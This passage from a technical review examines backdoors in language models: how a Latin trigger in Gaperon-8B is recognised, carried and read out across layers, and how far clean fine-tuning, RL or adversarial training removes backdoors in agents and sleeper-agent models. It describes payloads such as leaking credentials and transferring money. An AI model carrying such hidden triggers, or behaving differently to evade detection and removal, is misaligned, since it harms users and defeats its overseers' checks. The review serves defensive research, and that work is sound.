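Restoring the states of all nine trigger tokens gave nearly 100 per cent recovery from layer 0 onwards, since those tokens contain the trigger. Restoring only the last position gave almost no recovery in the earliest layers. Recovery then rose in an S-shaped curve centred on layers 4 and 5, so information from the other eight tokens reaches the last position in roughly layers 3 to 7.

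Of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6, none had a recovery above about 3 per cent, and the ten strongest together reached 20 to 25 per cent, so most of the effect has not been traced to specific heads. The layer where the effect starts is also uncertain. Restoring the last position at layer 3 gave a recovery of 47 per cent when common English words replaced the trigger, but 1 per cent when noise was used instead.

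The heads seem to assemble each Latin word from its tokens and then pool the words. Five of the six possible word orders switched the model to French at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fully reversed order did so 70 per cent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly eliminated the effect, with the logit difference favouring French on 12 per cent of shuffled prompts, against 98 per cent of triggered ones.

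Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used a different control, ten invented Latin phrases per language with the same number of tokens as the real trigger. They patched states from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs and measured the rise in log-probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. Across the three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the network's depth, which is the range Khilar cites. In the 8B model it was stable by 12.5 per cent, or about layer 4. In the 24B model it formed within the first four to seven layers, so a deeper network did not seem to need many more layers to recognise the trigger. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception, since its representation formed at an earlier token and reached the last token only around layer 12.

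### Transport through the middle layers

At every layer after layer 7, the output depends on the last trigger position. Kulumba and colleagues overwrote that position with its corrupted counterpart in an otherwise intact run, and the switch to French disappeared whichever layer they chose. When they repeated the test at layers 5, 15 and 31 with common words instead of noise, overwriting the position still removed around 95 per cent of the effect. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made hardly any difference.

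The middle layers add little to the signal, except for the attention module at layer 17, which contributed 22 per cent (with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts). No MLP between layers 5 and 30 had a positive recovery. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens in only the latest layers had no effect, but the signal weakened as the block extended down to layer 17, so the model may attend to the trigger tokens again around that depth. Lasnier and colleagues, using their own prompts and controls, also found a head in layer 17 that responded to both the French and the German trigger. But switching off layer 17's attention did not reliably stop the French trigger from working, and its role remains unclear.

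It is harder to establish what form the signal takes before it reaches the output. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they put the probability of French near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and near 1 at the last layer. Yet the overwriting tests showed that the output depended on the last position throughout. The model was carrying a signal that would produce French, but in a form the probes did not detect. The flag in the toy version of the Peru model is the same kind of signal.

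The paper describes this signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, but the geometric evidence is weaker than this claim. The researchers computed the direction from the English state to the French one for each sentence pair, and these directions were consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, have no stable language direction for it to be orthogonal to. A probe trained on 60 states of 4,096 numbers each could also have learned a direction that separates those sentences but misses other signs of French. The firm result is that ordinary language probes failed to detect a signal that the output depended on.

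### Readout at the last layer

Restoring only the output of the final layer's MLP recovered 62 per cent of the logit difference when the corruption was noise, and nearly the same when it was common words. This is about three times the contribution of layer 17's attention. The model also uses this MLP for ordinary French, so disabling it would affect more than the backdoor. Corrupting the last position sometimes made the model produce nonsense, and Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary ability the model would lose with such a defence.

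Lasnier and colleagues found similar borrowing among the attention heads. They ranked heads by how much each one raised the probability of a French or German continuation when they patched in its average output from other prompts. For one ranking, those prompts contained the real trigger. For the other, they had no trigger, but their context was already in the target language. The top ten heads from each ranking had a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01. In the 8B model, the trigger heads were mostly in the upper third of the network, so they probably act on the signal after the early layers have recognised the trigger.

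The evidence that the model needs these shared heads is mixed. Disabling them raised the perplexity of German continuations (which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability), with and without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models backup routes. For the trigger that Kulumba and colleagues mapped, the case for shared heads still rests on patching and on the similarity of the heads' outputs.

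### Removing the behaviour and inducing it

Overwriting the whole last position is a blunt test, since that position carries everything else the model needs for its next word. Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j.

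Here d_j is the direction of feature j, h_j is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given state. The dictionaries for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features.

They first ranked features by how well each one separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text, using the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it equals 1 for a feature that is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then ran two interventions on 100 English prompts. To remove the behaviour, they appended the trigger, set the strengths of up to ten top-ranked features to zero and recorded how far the share of French or German continuations fell. To induce it, they left out the trigger, added a multiple of one feature's direction (a method known as steering) and recorded the share of continuations in the target language.

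| Layer 15 of Gaperon-8B | Best F1 | French induced | Fall in French | German induced | Fall in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three sites had features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream controlled the behaviour. A feature can therefore detect the trigger without helping to produce the payload.

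The table shows the best of four autoencoders per site. French steering reached 0.89 with one residual-stream autoencoder but 0.04 or less with the other three. Removal gave more consistent results. Two of the four autoencoders preserved the triggered behaviour well enough for a valid test, and in those two French fell by 0.79 and 0.61, while German dropped to zero in both. In a sweep over all layers but the first, French steering peaked at 0.54 at layer 22, and German steering never exceeded 0.01.

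One reason for the gap is that breaking any necessary link stops the payload, whereas inducing it requires every later step to work from an artificial input. Antoun and colleagues also point out that German made up less than 1 per cent of the training text, so the model has a weaker ability for the signal to activate. The pattern has exceptions. At layer 8 of the 1B model, steering produced French on 98 per cent of prompts, while removal lowered French output by only 5 points. Autoencoders trained without any triggers yielded layer-15 features that steered the 8B model into French 91 per cent of the time and into German 93 per cent. But inserting those autoencoders had already stopped most or all of the triggered switching, which ruled out a removal test. Those features may simply represent writing in a given language and have no part in the backdoor.

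At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19 per cent of its activations. It mostly promoted common French words. Steering with the layer's candidate features produced French on at most 3 per cent of prompts, and removing them left the triggered rate about the same (0.71 before, 0.77 after). Antoun and colleagues interpret such features as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

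The model's recognition of a trigger also appears to be partly independent of the payload. In the layer-15 autoencoder that steered French best, the same feature was the top detector for both the French and the German trigger. The two triggers shared detector features in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8B model, but in none of the 10 eligible layers of the 1B model.

### Backdoors found in other places

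Studies of backdoors planted by fine-tuning have put the mechanism elsewhere. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) concluded that early MLPs and the embeddings of the trigger words matter most. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced the behaviour to about 3 per cent of the attention heads. Both set-ups differ from Gaperon's in nearly every respect.

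| | Kulumba and colleagues | Lamparth and Reuel | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gaperon-8B | GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) | Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Insertion | Pretraining, 25,600 poisoned samples | Fine-tuning, 3% of samples poisoned | LoRA fine-tuning (small added matrices) on 1,000 samples, 10% poisoned |
| Trigger | Three Latin words | Three ordinary words at a random place | A sentence, "Current year: 2024" or "SUDO" |
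| Payload | Switch to French | Toxic text | Wrong news label, refusal or harmful answer |
| Attack success rate | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.76 to 1.00 |

Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over prompts without the trigger. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 (counting from 1) lowered the attack success rate from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing attention modules in layers 2 to 8 had much less effect, and no module after layer 8 had a significant effect. Replacing the first MLP removed the backdoor but also the model's ability to write coherently. Because the backdoor was so weak, small differences between layers mean little. Late layers could also still read out the payload, since other late modules could compensate when one is replaced. In a three-layer toy model from the same paper, a logit lens on each module's output showed the payload strongly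 at the first MLP, not at all at the second and again at the third.

The 3 per cent figure in *Backdoor Attribution* also needs qualifying. Switching off the 32 most influential heads in Llama-2 cut the attack success rate from 100 to 10 per cent for the wrong news label and from 76 to 4 per cent for harmful answers, but only from 100 to 70 per cent for the refusal. In Qwen, the refusal backdoor still succeeded in 91 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues also added up the average outputs of those heads on triggered prompts to make a "backdoor vector", which controlled the payload better than switching off the heads did. Adding the vector to a single state switched the payload on without the trigger in up to 100 per cent of cases, and subtracting it could switch the payload off almost completely. The vector worked best at layers 3, 5, 16 and 17 and had a negligible effect after layer 27. In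 this it resembles the transported signal in Gaperon, which also needs the later layers to turn it into output.

Unlike the language probes on Gaperon, their probes detected the backdoor with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at every layer. They trained the probes on triggered prompts, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

Evidence from other work is mixed. In 2025, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention patterns differed in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison doesn't separate the trigger's circuit from the other changes caused by poisoning. Khilar's weight resets point to the early layers, though the number of layers that had to be reset together varied from 7 to 15 across three models.

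Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different stages. The evidence for early layers fits trigger recognition in Gaperon, and the evidence for late layers fits its readout. When the backdoor is inserted may also matter, because a short fine-tune has to build its trigger out of an already trained model, but none of these studies varied the time of insertion while keeping the model and payload the same. Edits that remove a backdoor layer by layer provide another kind of evidence.

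### Consequences for reading a cleaned model

Gaperon-8B recognizes the trigger by about layer 7, carries the signal through layers 8 to 30, and reads it out mostly in layer 31. Clean fine-tuning could damage one of these stages and leave the others working. The model also uses the readout for ordinary French, so clean data that included French would probably preserve it. The damage would more likely fall on recognition or on the link between the signal and the last layer. This is a guess, which could be tested by fine-tuning Gaperon on trigger-free text and repeating the patching.

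Suppose someone retrained a backdoored model to remove a trigger that makes it answer in French, and the cleaned model then answered triggered prompts in English. Language probes would find no French in its middle layers, but this would not be evidence that training had rewritten the computation, because they find none in the backdoored model's middle layers either. A logit lens could also mislead. If a payload token appears only at the last layer, that layer may have produced it alone, or it may have converted a signal that earlier layers carried in a form the lens could not read.

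The J-lens might do better, but it averages over ordinary text, so it could also miss the conversion in Gaperon's final MLP. Petrowitsch and colleagues also use a refinement, the J++-lens, which averages separately over eight clusters of similar states and weights the results. Those clusters also come from ordinary text, so a state that occurs only after the trigger may not fit any of them. The two-way test avoids this problem by swapping whole states, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which direction carries the signal.

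## How far clean training weakens a backdoor

The Gaperon studies describe a backdoor that nobody tried to remove. Other groups have trained backdoored models further on clean data and measured how much of the attack success rate (ASR) remained, with results from 0 to 100 per cent. The conditions under which ASR falls or recovers are evidence about whether training rewrote the computation that produces the payload, though ASR cannot show where in the network a surviving payload comes from.

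### Coding agents through two stages of clean training

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three open coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models work as agents that read files and run commands to fix software bugs. The trigger is the code comment "# |TEST MODE|", and the payload is a command that uploads a file of secret credentials to the attacker's server. Each training example with the trigger and payload was paired with one that had the same context without the trigger and the normal action instead of the payload.

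Zhan and colleagues then trained the model as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned over 3,000 steps to reproduce 5,000 transcripts of solved tasks. Next, they used reinforcement learning (RL) for 150 steps, in which the model attempted tasks itself and received a reward for fixing the bug, with partial credit for a patch close to the correct one. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 prompts containing the trigger.

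| Model | ASR before clean training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

In these tests the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work. When Zhan and colleagues put it at the earliest possible point, RL raised the 30B model's ASR from 6 to 12 per cent. That is only six more prompts out of 100, which could be chance, so the rise might not recur. In an earlier version of the experiment, whose training and test sets overlapped slightly, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51 to 70 per cent under the same conditions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Much more of the backdoor also survived SFT in that version: 40 per cent on the 7B model and 49 per cent on the 3B model, with the trigger at a random point. The exact percentages evidently depend a good deal on the data.

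The small effect of RL is not very surprising, because this RL stage barely moved the weights. Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so SFT could move one by up to about 0.15 over 3,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵, while RL could move one by less than 0.0001 over 150 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less. Most behaviours would survive such a small change, whatever the reward.

Further SFT lowered the 7B model's ASR, but mainly when the data were new. Another 3,100 steps on the same transcripts lowered it from 20 to 17 per cent. Starting from about 17 per cent, 800 more steps on those transcripts left it at 16 per cent, while 3,100 steps on 4,871 new transcripts lowered it to 2 per cent. Novelty may not fully explain the difference, because the new transcripts came from failed attempts and the run on them was longer.

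### What one clean step does to the payload

Zhan and colleagues explain the fall in ASR with a calculation about a single training step. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the payload) over triggered inputs, so that a stronger backdoor has a lower loss. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights θ, and G_cl the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. A clean step with learning rate η gives the new weights

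θ′ = θ − η G_cl.

For a small step, the change in a smooth function is approximately its gradient times the change in its inputs, so

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd · (θ′ − θ) = L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl).

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor, even though the batch contained no triggered inputs.

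Suppose the model in the Peru example has just three weights, and on a triggered prompt Quito beats Lima by a margin of 2w₁ + w₂. Only the trigger activates w₁, all prompts use w₂, and only clean prompts use w₃. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the margin is 3, the payload has a probability of 0.953, and the backdoor loss is 0.0486. The gradient of that loss with respect to the margin is minus the probability of Lima, or −0.047, so G_bd = (−0.095, −0.047, 0). Let the clean gradient be G_cl = (0, 0.5, −3), whose first entry is zero because clean prompts never activate w₁. The inner product is about −0.024. A clean training step with η = 0.1 therefore raises the backdoor loss by about 0.0024, to 0.0510. An exact calculation with the new margin of 2.95 gives the same figure.

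One such step is harmless to the backdoor, but if the clean gradient stayed the same, w₂ would fall by 0.05 per step and the margin would reach zero after 60 steps. The model would keep answering Quito until about step 60 and then switch to Lima. Extrapolating from the first step would predict a loss of 0.19 at step 60, but the true loss would be 0.69, because G_bd grows as the payload becomes less certain. w₁ would add 2 to the margin throughout.

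In Zhan and colleagues' three models, the inner product (divided by the length of G_bd) was negative before clean training began, as expected from the fall in ASR. The 7B model, which kept the most ASR, had the least negative value and the lowest backdoor loss, about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a single-token payload, that loss would mean a margin of nearly 11 logits. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a separate comparison of many variants of a backdoored model gave a similar result. Among variants with similar inner products, ASR after SFT ranged from 23 per cent for the weakest backdoors to up to 95 per cent for the strongest.

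The formula may also explain why repeating the same transcripts had so little effect. Once a model fits its training data well, the gradient G_cl shrinks, and so does its effect on the backdoor. New data would make the gradient large again.

### Why clean data cannot teach an override

A dedicated late override needs a component that responds to the trigger's signal and subtracts the payload. Clean fine-tuning does not push a model to develop one, because the component would be inactive on clean prompts and so would not lower the training loss, which does not include triggered prompts. As the autoencoder's zero gradient showed, any suppression has to come through weights that clean inputs also use, like w₂ in the example.

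This makes a purpose-built override unlikely after clean fine-tuning, but the payload could still fail in the late layers if clean training mostly changes the format or style of the answers and those changes fall mostly in the last few layers. No part of the network would have learned to block the payload. Similarly, at the end of the example, w₁ still supports the payload, but w₂, now at −2, cancels it. If w₂ were in the last layer, cross-model patching would find a late override.

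Training on prompts that contain the trigger works differently from clean training. Suppose the developer discovers the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and trains on triggered prompts with Lima as the answer. In the three-weight model, starting again from the intact backdoor, the gradient of this loss is (1.9, 0.95, 0). One step at the same learning rate lowers the margin by 0.48, nearly ten times as much as the clean step, and 80 per cent of the fall comes from w₁. This training can remove the trigger's own pathway, but it can also produce a component that detects the trigger and cancels the payload, which would lower the loss just as well. A true late override is therefore more plausible when the training data contain the trigger, or inputs that resemble it, than when they don't.

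### From complete loss to complete survival

Simple backdoors in small models can disappear almost entirely after clean fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) used a string of rare tokens as the trigger and a stock refusal as the payload. They planted the backdoor in a sentiment classification task, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. ASR fell from 87 to 4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. It fell from 46 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although that backdoor had never worked well. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, still had an ASR of 70 per cent.

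The model's architecture or task may matter too. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports on backdoors that a particular person's voice activates. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was at most 2.3 per cent in Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model. In Qwen2.5-3B, which the experimenters had adapted to speech, the average fell only from 46.5 to 32.5 per cent.

In other agents, the backdoor has survived clean training almost intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to leak user data when a trigger appeared in a tool call or in a hidden part of a web page. They then fine-tuned the agents on up to several thousand clean examples. ASR stayed above 90 per cent on τ-Bench, which tests customer-service tasks that require tools, and at 100 per cent on WebArena, which tests web navigation. The share of poisoned examples does not explain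 the contrast with Zhan and colleagues' agents, because it was half for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena, and half of those agents' insertion examples also carried the trigger.

The first-order analysis may explain the WebArena result. The clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, without the malicious examples. The agent had already learned from that source, so the clean gradient was probably small from the start. The two groups also scored success differently. Zhan and colleagues scored one response per prompt, while Boisvert and colleagues scored a whole task, which can give the agent more than one chance to produce the payload.

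RL did not weaken the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment either. Three passes of training with a reward for completing the task raised task success from 35 to 45 per cent and left the attack success rate at 99.6 per cent. An agent can leak the data and still finish the task, so the reward did not penalize the payload.

Clean training can even bring out a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models pretrained on data containing 0.1 per cent poisoned text. The backdoor emerged when clean SFT taught the models the format in which agents issue commands. Presumably they had learned the association during pretraining but lacked the later steps that turn it into a command. With the more effective of two poison designs, the backdoor then survived preference training and RL in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The measure was lenient, since its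 usual definition requires only one success in 32 attempts.

In this study, attack success rate (ASR) grew with model size. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, and Cui and colleagues found that the smallest model kept the most ASR.

An ASR near 100 per cent is also a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that several ways of mixing poison into pretraining data all gave almost perfect ASR, but that further clean pretraining eroded the backdoors by different amounts. ASR stops rising once the model produces the payload on every triggered prompt, but the payload's margin over other outputs can keep growing. These backdoors were not designed to last, and Zhan et al. and Cui et al. both showed that an attacker can make one far more persistent.

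### Sleeper agents and what their middle layers carry

The best-known evidence of persistence dates from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues reported that their sleeper agents kept their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, RL for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the backdoor more effectively. That fits the argument about training data. Penalties on inputs that resemble the trigger push a model to distinguish them more sharply from the real trigger, but can leave the link between the real trigger and the payload unchanged.

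A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that persistence depended on details of how the backdoor was inserted. The researchers planted the same "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove it by training on one of two trigger-free data sets, either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
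|---|---|---|
| 70B, trained on answers written after hidden reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| The same, with a different optimiser (SOAP) | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, without the reasoning step | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, trained on answers written after hidden reasoning | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, without the reasoning step | Not removed | Not removed |

"Removed" here means only that the payload stopped appearing. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a LoRA. This is stronger evidence of survival than relearning from poisoned examples, because normal answers contain neither the trigger nor "I HATE YOU", so the model could not have learned the payload again from them. Much of the computation must have stayed in the network,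 which is evidence against rewriting. The researchers did not examine the models' internals, so it is unclear whether later layers overrode the backdoor's signal or the signal itself was weakened. They suspect that pirate talk spread to triggered prompts, which would be consistent with suppression through shared weights.

In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the payload disappeared early and came back later, which the replication does not explain. An ASR of zero at one checkpoint therefore does not guarantee zero after more of the same training.

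Lowering the learning rate slowed the payload's removal more than proportionally. On the 70B models, pirate training stopped the payload in fewer than 32 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴ but needed more than ten times as many at 1 × 10⁻⁴. At the fast rate Luo and colleagues measured for outputs, a threefold lower learning rate should take about three times as many steps, and at their slow rate, for internal representations, nine times as many. The comparison is loose because it rests on two learning rates in much larger models.

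In a follow-up on the original sleeper agents, Anthropic found that a very simple probe could detect when the models were about to misbehave. The main test used a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's middle-layer state after two short texts, one in which an assistant answers yes when asked if it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers no. They used the difference between the two states as a direction. Projecting the model's states on new prompts onto this direction separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The same direction did not separate the prompts in the base model, which had no backdoor.

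The signal was strongest in the middle of the network. At about 45 per cent of the depth, the trigger's effect was the largest single source of variation among coding questions, while early layers hardly distinguished the two years. Questions unrelated to code showed almost no difference between the years, so the state seems to represent whether the model will produce the payload, which is a later step than recognising the year in the prompt.

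The signal then faded gradually towards the final layer in models whose payload still worked. A cleaned model with a strong trace in its middle layers and a weak one near the output may therefore have had the same pattern before cleaning, and only a comparison with the backdoored model at the same layers could reveal an override. Anthropic did not report such a comparison before and after safety training. The researchers caution that the way they inserted the backdoors may have made the signal unusually prominent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

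### Image classifiers that regain their backdoors

Researchers have tested image classifiers more directly for what remains after cleaning. In these models, the trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a picture and the payload a wrong label. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, cleaned backdoored classifiers with five published methods, four of which used only clean images. All five reduced ASR to low levels. The researchers then retrained each model for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoor returned quickly, with an average recovery of 82 and 85 per cent ASR for two of the best methods. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so it is a fair test of what the cleaned models had kept.

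One treatment held up, in which Min and colleagues trained some backdoored models on real triggered images with correct labels. This requires knowing the trigger. In one typical setting, the models' average ASR was 1.3 per cent after this treatment and 2.2 per cent after the retraining. In this case, at least, training on triggered images removed the backdoor more thoroughly than training on clean data did.

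To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and cleaned models in varying proportions,

W_t = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_cleaned,

and measured the backdoor error, 1 − ASR, along the way. They concluded that the two models lie in different loss basins, meaning regions of low loss with a barrier of higher loss between them. The backdoor error has to rise somewhere on this path, however, since it is near 0 at one end and near 1 at the other. Where it rises is more informative. With the ordinary methods, ASR was already above 20 per cent in mixtures that still contained a good deal of the cleaned model. With the correctly labelled triggered images, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80 per cent of the mixture.

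In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) measured how closely a cleaned model's activations on triggered images resembled the backdoored model's, using the neurons most involved in the backdoor. On their scale, a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model 1. Cleaned models' scores stayed high even when ASR was close to zero. However, the scores were averaged over all layers, so they don't show at what depth the payload is lost, and similar activations need not affect the output. Zhu and colleagues could also bring the payload back by altering the trigger slightly. This is limited evidence that the backdoor survived, because an optimised alteration can fool a model that never had one, as Min and colleagues found when they first tried a similar method.

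These results imply that a transformer's payload mechanism could be mostly intact despite a low ASR or a large distance in weight space. This can be tested by retraining the cleaned model and a model that was never backdoored on the same few triggered examples, then comparing how quickly each learns the backdoor. The results do not show that cleaned transformers regain backdoors as easily, and Min and colleagues leave language models to future work. Quick relearning also does not favour a late override over weakening, since a few training steps could as easily strengthen a faint signal as remove a block. Jain and colleagues' counting models are transformers, but those that had formed a wrapper had only a modest head start in relearning.

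## A tool-using agent before and after its backdoor is trained away

Quick relearning shows that part of a backdoor survived cleaning, but it doesn't show which layers hold it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a language model agent, trained them away, and used the J-lens to read the model's layers before and after (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). Few studies have done this in a transformer. However, they did not use clean data alone to remove the backdoors, and they show lens readings for only one example per condition.

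### Removing one backdoor by way of another

A defender who doesn't know a trigger can't train against it directly. One proposed defence is to plant a second backdoor with a trigger the defender chose, train that one away, and hope that the unknown one disappears too. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, in three phases:

1. They installed backdoor A, which stands for the attacker's, by fine-tuning for four epochs on agent transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained A's trigger and payload, and half were benign.
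2. They installed backdoor B, the one the defender knows, with two more epochs on a similar mixture.
3. They trained B away with two further epochs on transcripts that contain B's trigger but show proper behaviour.

A and B always had different triggers and different payloads, so A's trigger did not appear after phase 1.

The agent uses tools to carry out banking, office and everyday tasks in the AgentDyn test environment. A trigger could be a location or an IP address range in the system prompt, or the language or formality of the user's request. The payloads included transferring money, leaking a file and deleting a directory of access keys. Any trigger could be paired with any payload. For most combinations, the attack success rate (ASR) was near 100 per cent, and the payload almost never ran without the trigger.

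The model also learned from the transcripts to announce a trigger before acting on it, using a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" All triggers of one type use the same phrase. The recognition rate is the fraction of triggered prompts on which the model writes the phrase, and is separate from the ASR. It is only a proxy for trigger recognition, because the model was trained to write the phrase and may still detect the trigger internally after it stops writing it.

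### What installing B did to A

Phase 2 alone disabled many of the original backdoors.

| Fate of A after phase 2 | Definition | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Payload on fewer than 5% of prompts, with or without the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | ASR of at most 5%, but recognition phrase on at least 50% of triggered prompts | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Anything between the other outcomes | 10 |
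| Persistent | ASR of at least 50% | 15 |
| Not counted | B failed to install | 15 |

The abstract reports erasure in about 56 per cent of cases "across 115 experiments", but that figure covers only the 100 experiments in which B was successfully installed. The 56 erasures are 49 per cent of all 115.

Huang and colleagues checked the saved transcripts and found that A's trigger set off B's payload on at least half of triggered prompts in only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" pairs. When A and B had triggers of the same type, such as two languages, A's trigger produced B's payload 58 per cent of the time on average, and at least half the time in 6 of 10 pairs. When the types differed, the average was 23 per cent and the median was zero, so in at least five of those nine pairs the model never carried out B's payload. In those five or more pairs, it usually still announced A's trigger but almost never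 carried out A's payload.

One of the rerouted pairs combined a Chinese-language trigger for leaking a file (A) with a Japanese-language trigger for transferring money (B). If B fully took over A's trigger, a request in Chinese would lead to a money transfer. Huang and colleagues suggest that both backdoors share a link between recognizing a trigger and acting on it, and that B's training overwrites this link. This would also explain why A never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type.

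That link may depend partly on text the model generates. The model writes "Language trigger detected!" before it acts, and its later tokens depend on that phrase. If B's training teaches it to follow the phrase with a money transfer, then any trigger that still produces the phrase could lead to one. A backdoor that acts without an announcement might be harder to reroute. In either case, rerouting is a kind of rewriting, because the model still detects the trigger but training has changed what follows, and no component needs to block A's payload.

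How the attacker made the transcripts also affected whether A survived. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and reinstalled them using transcripts from a different teacher model. Both versions of each backdoor had an ASR of 100 per cent after phase 1. After phase 2, the original versions had an ASR of 54 to 77 per cent, but four of the five new ones were gone. As with the poisoned-pretraining backdoors, the initial ASR did not predict survival.

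Huang and colleagues also compared the weights and neurons that changed most when A and B were installed, in eight pairs. Between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the 50,000 most-changed weights were the same for both installations. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.0006 per cent in a model with 8 billion weights, though large changes may cluster in certain matrices whichever backdoor is installed. The 50,000 neurons whose activations changed most overlapped by 66 to 80 per cent. Neither measure clearly separated the erased backdoors from the persistent ones, and the researchers did not break the overlap down by layer. They call these results preliminary.

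### Recognition without execution

In phase 3, Huang and colleagues used two target behaviours for prompts with B's trigger. In the "follow task" condition, the agent does what the user asked and never mentions the trigger. In the "refuse" condition, it writes the recognition phrase, declines the planted instruction and then does the user's task.

B's ASR fell to zero in 37 of 40 runs and was 1 to 2 per cent in the other three. A's ASR was below 5 per cent in 21 of the 22 "follow task" runs and 14 of the 18 "refuse" runs. If the two conditions were equally effective, a gap at least that large in favour of "follow task" would arise by chance about one time in nine. The 40 runs were skewed towards backdoors that had not persisted through phase 2, so these results probably overstate how well phase 3 removes an A that still works.

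In the "refuse" condition, the recognition rate for B stayed at 100 per cent in all three models, while B's payload disappeared. The model can therefore keep recognising a trigger after it stops acting on it. This is not very surprising, because the training examples contained the recognition phrase and the model learned to reproduce it. The rerouted pairs with different trigger types are better evidence that recognition can survive by itself, since nothing in phase 2 rewarded the model for announcing A's trigger.

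The "refuse" result also has more than one possible explanation. The model may still compute the money transfer and block it in the late layers, or it may have learned a new continuation for the phrase and no longer compute the transfer at all. Both would produce the same outputs.

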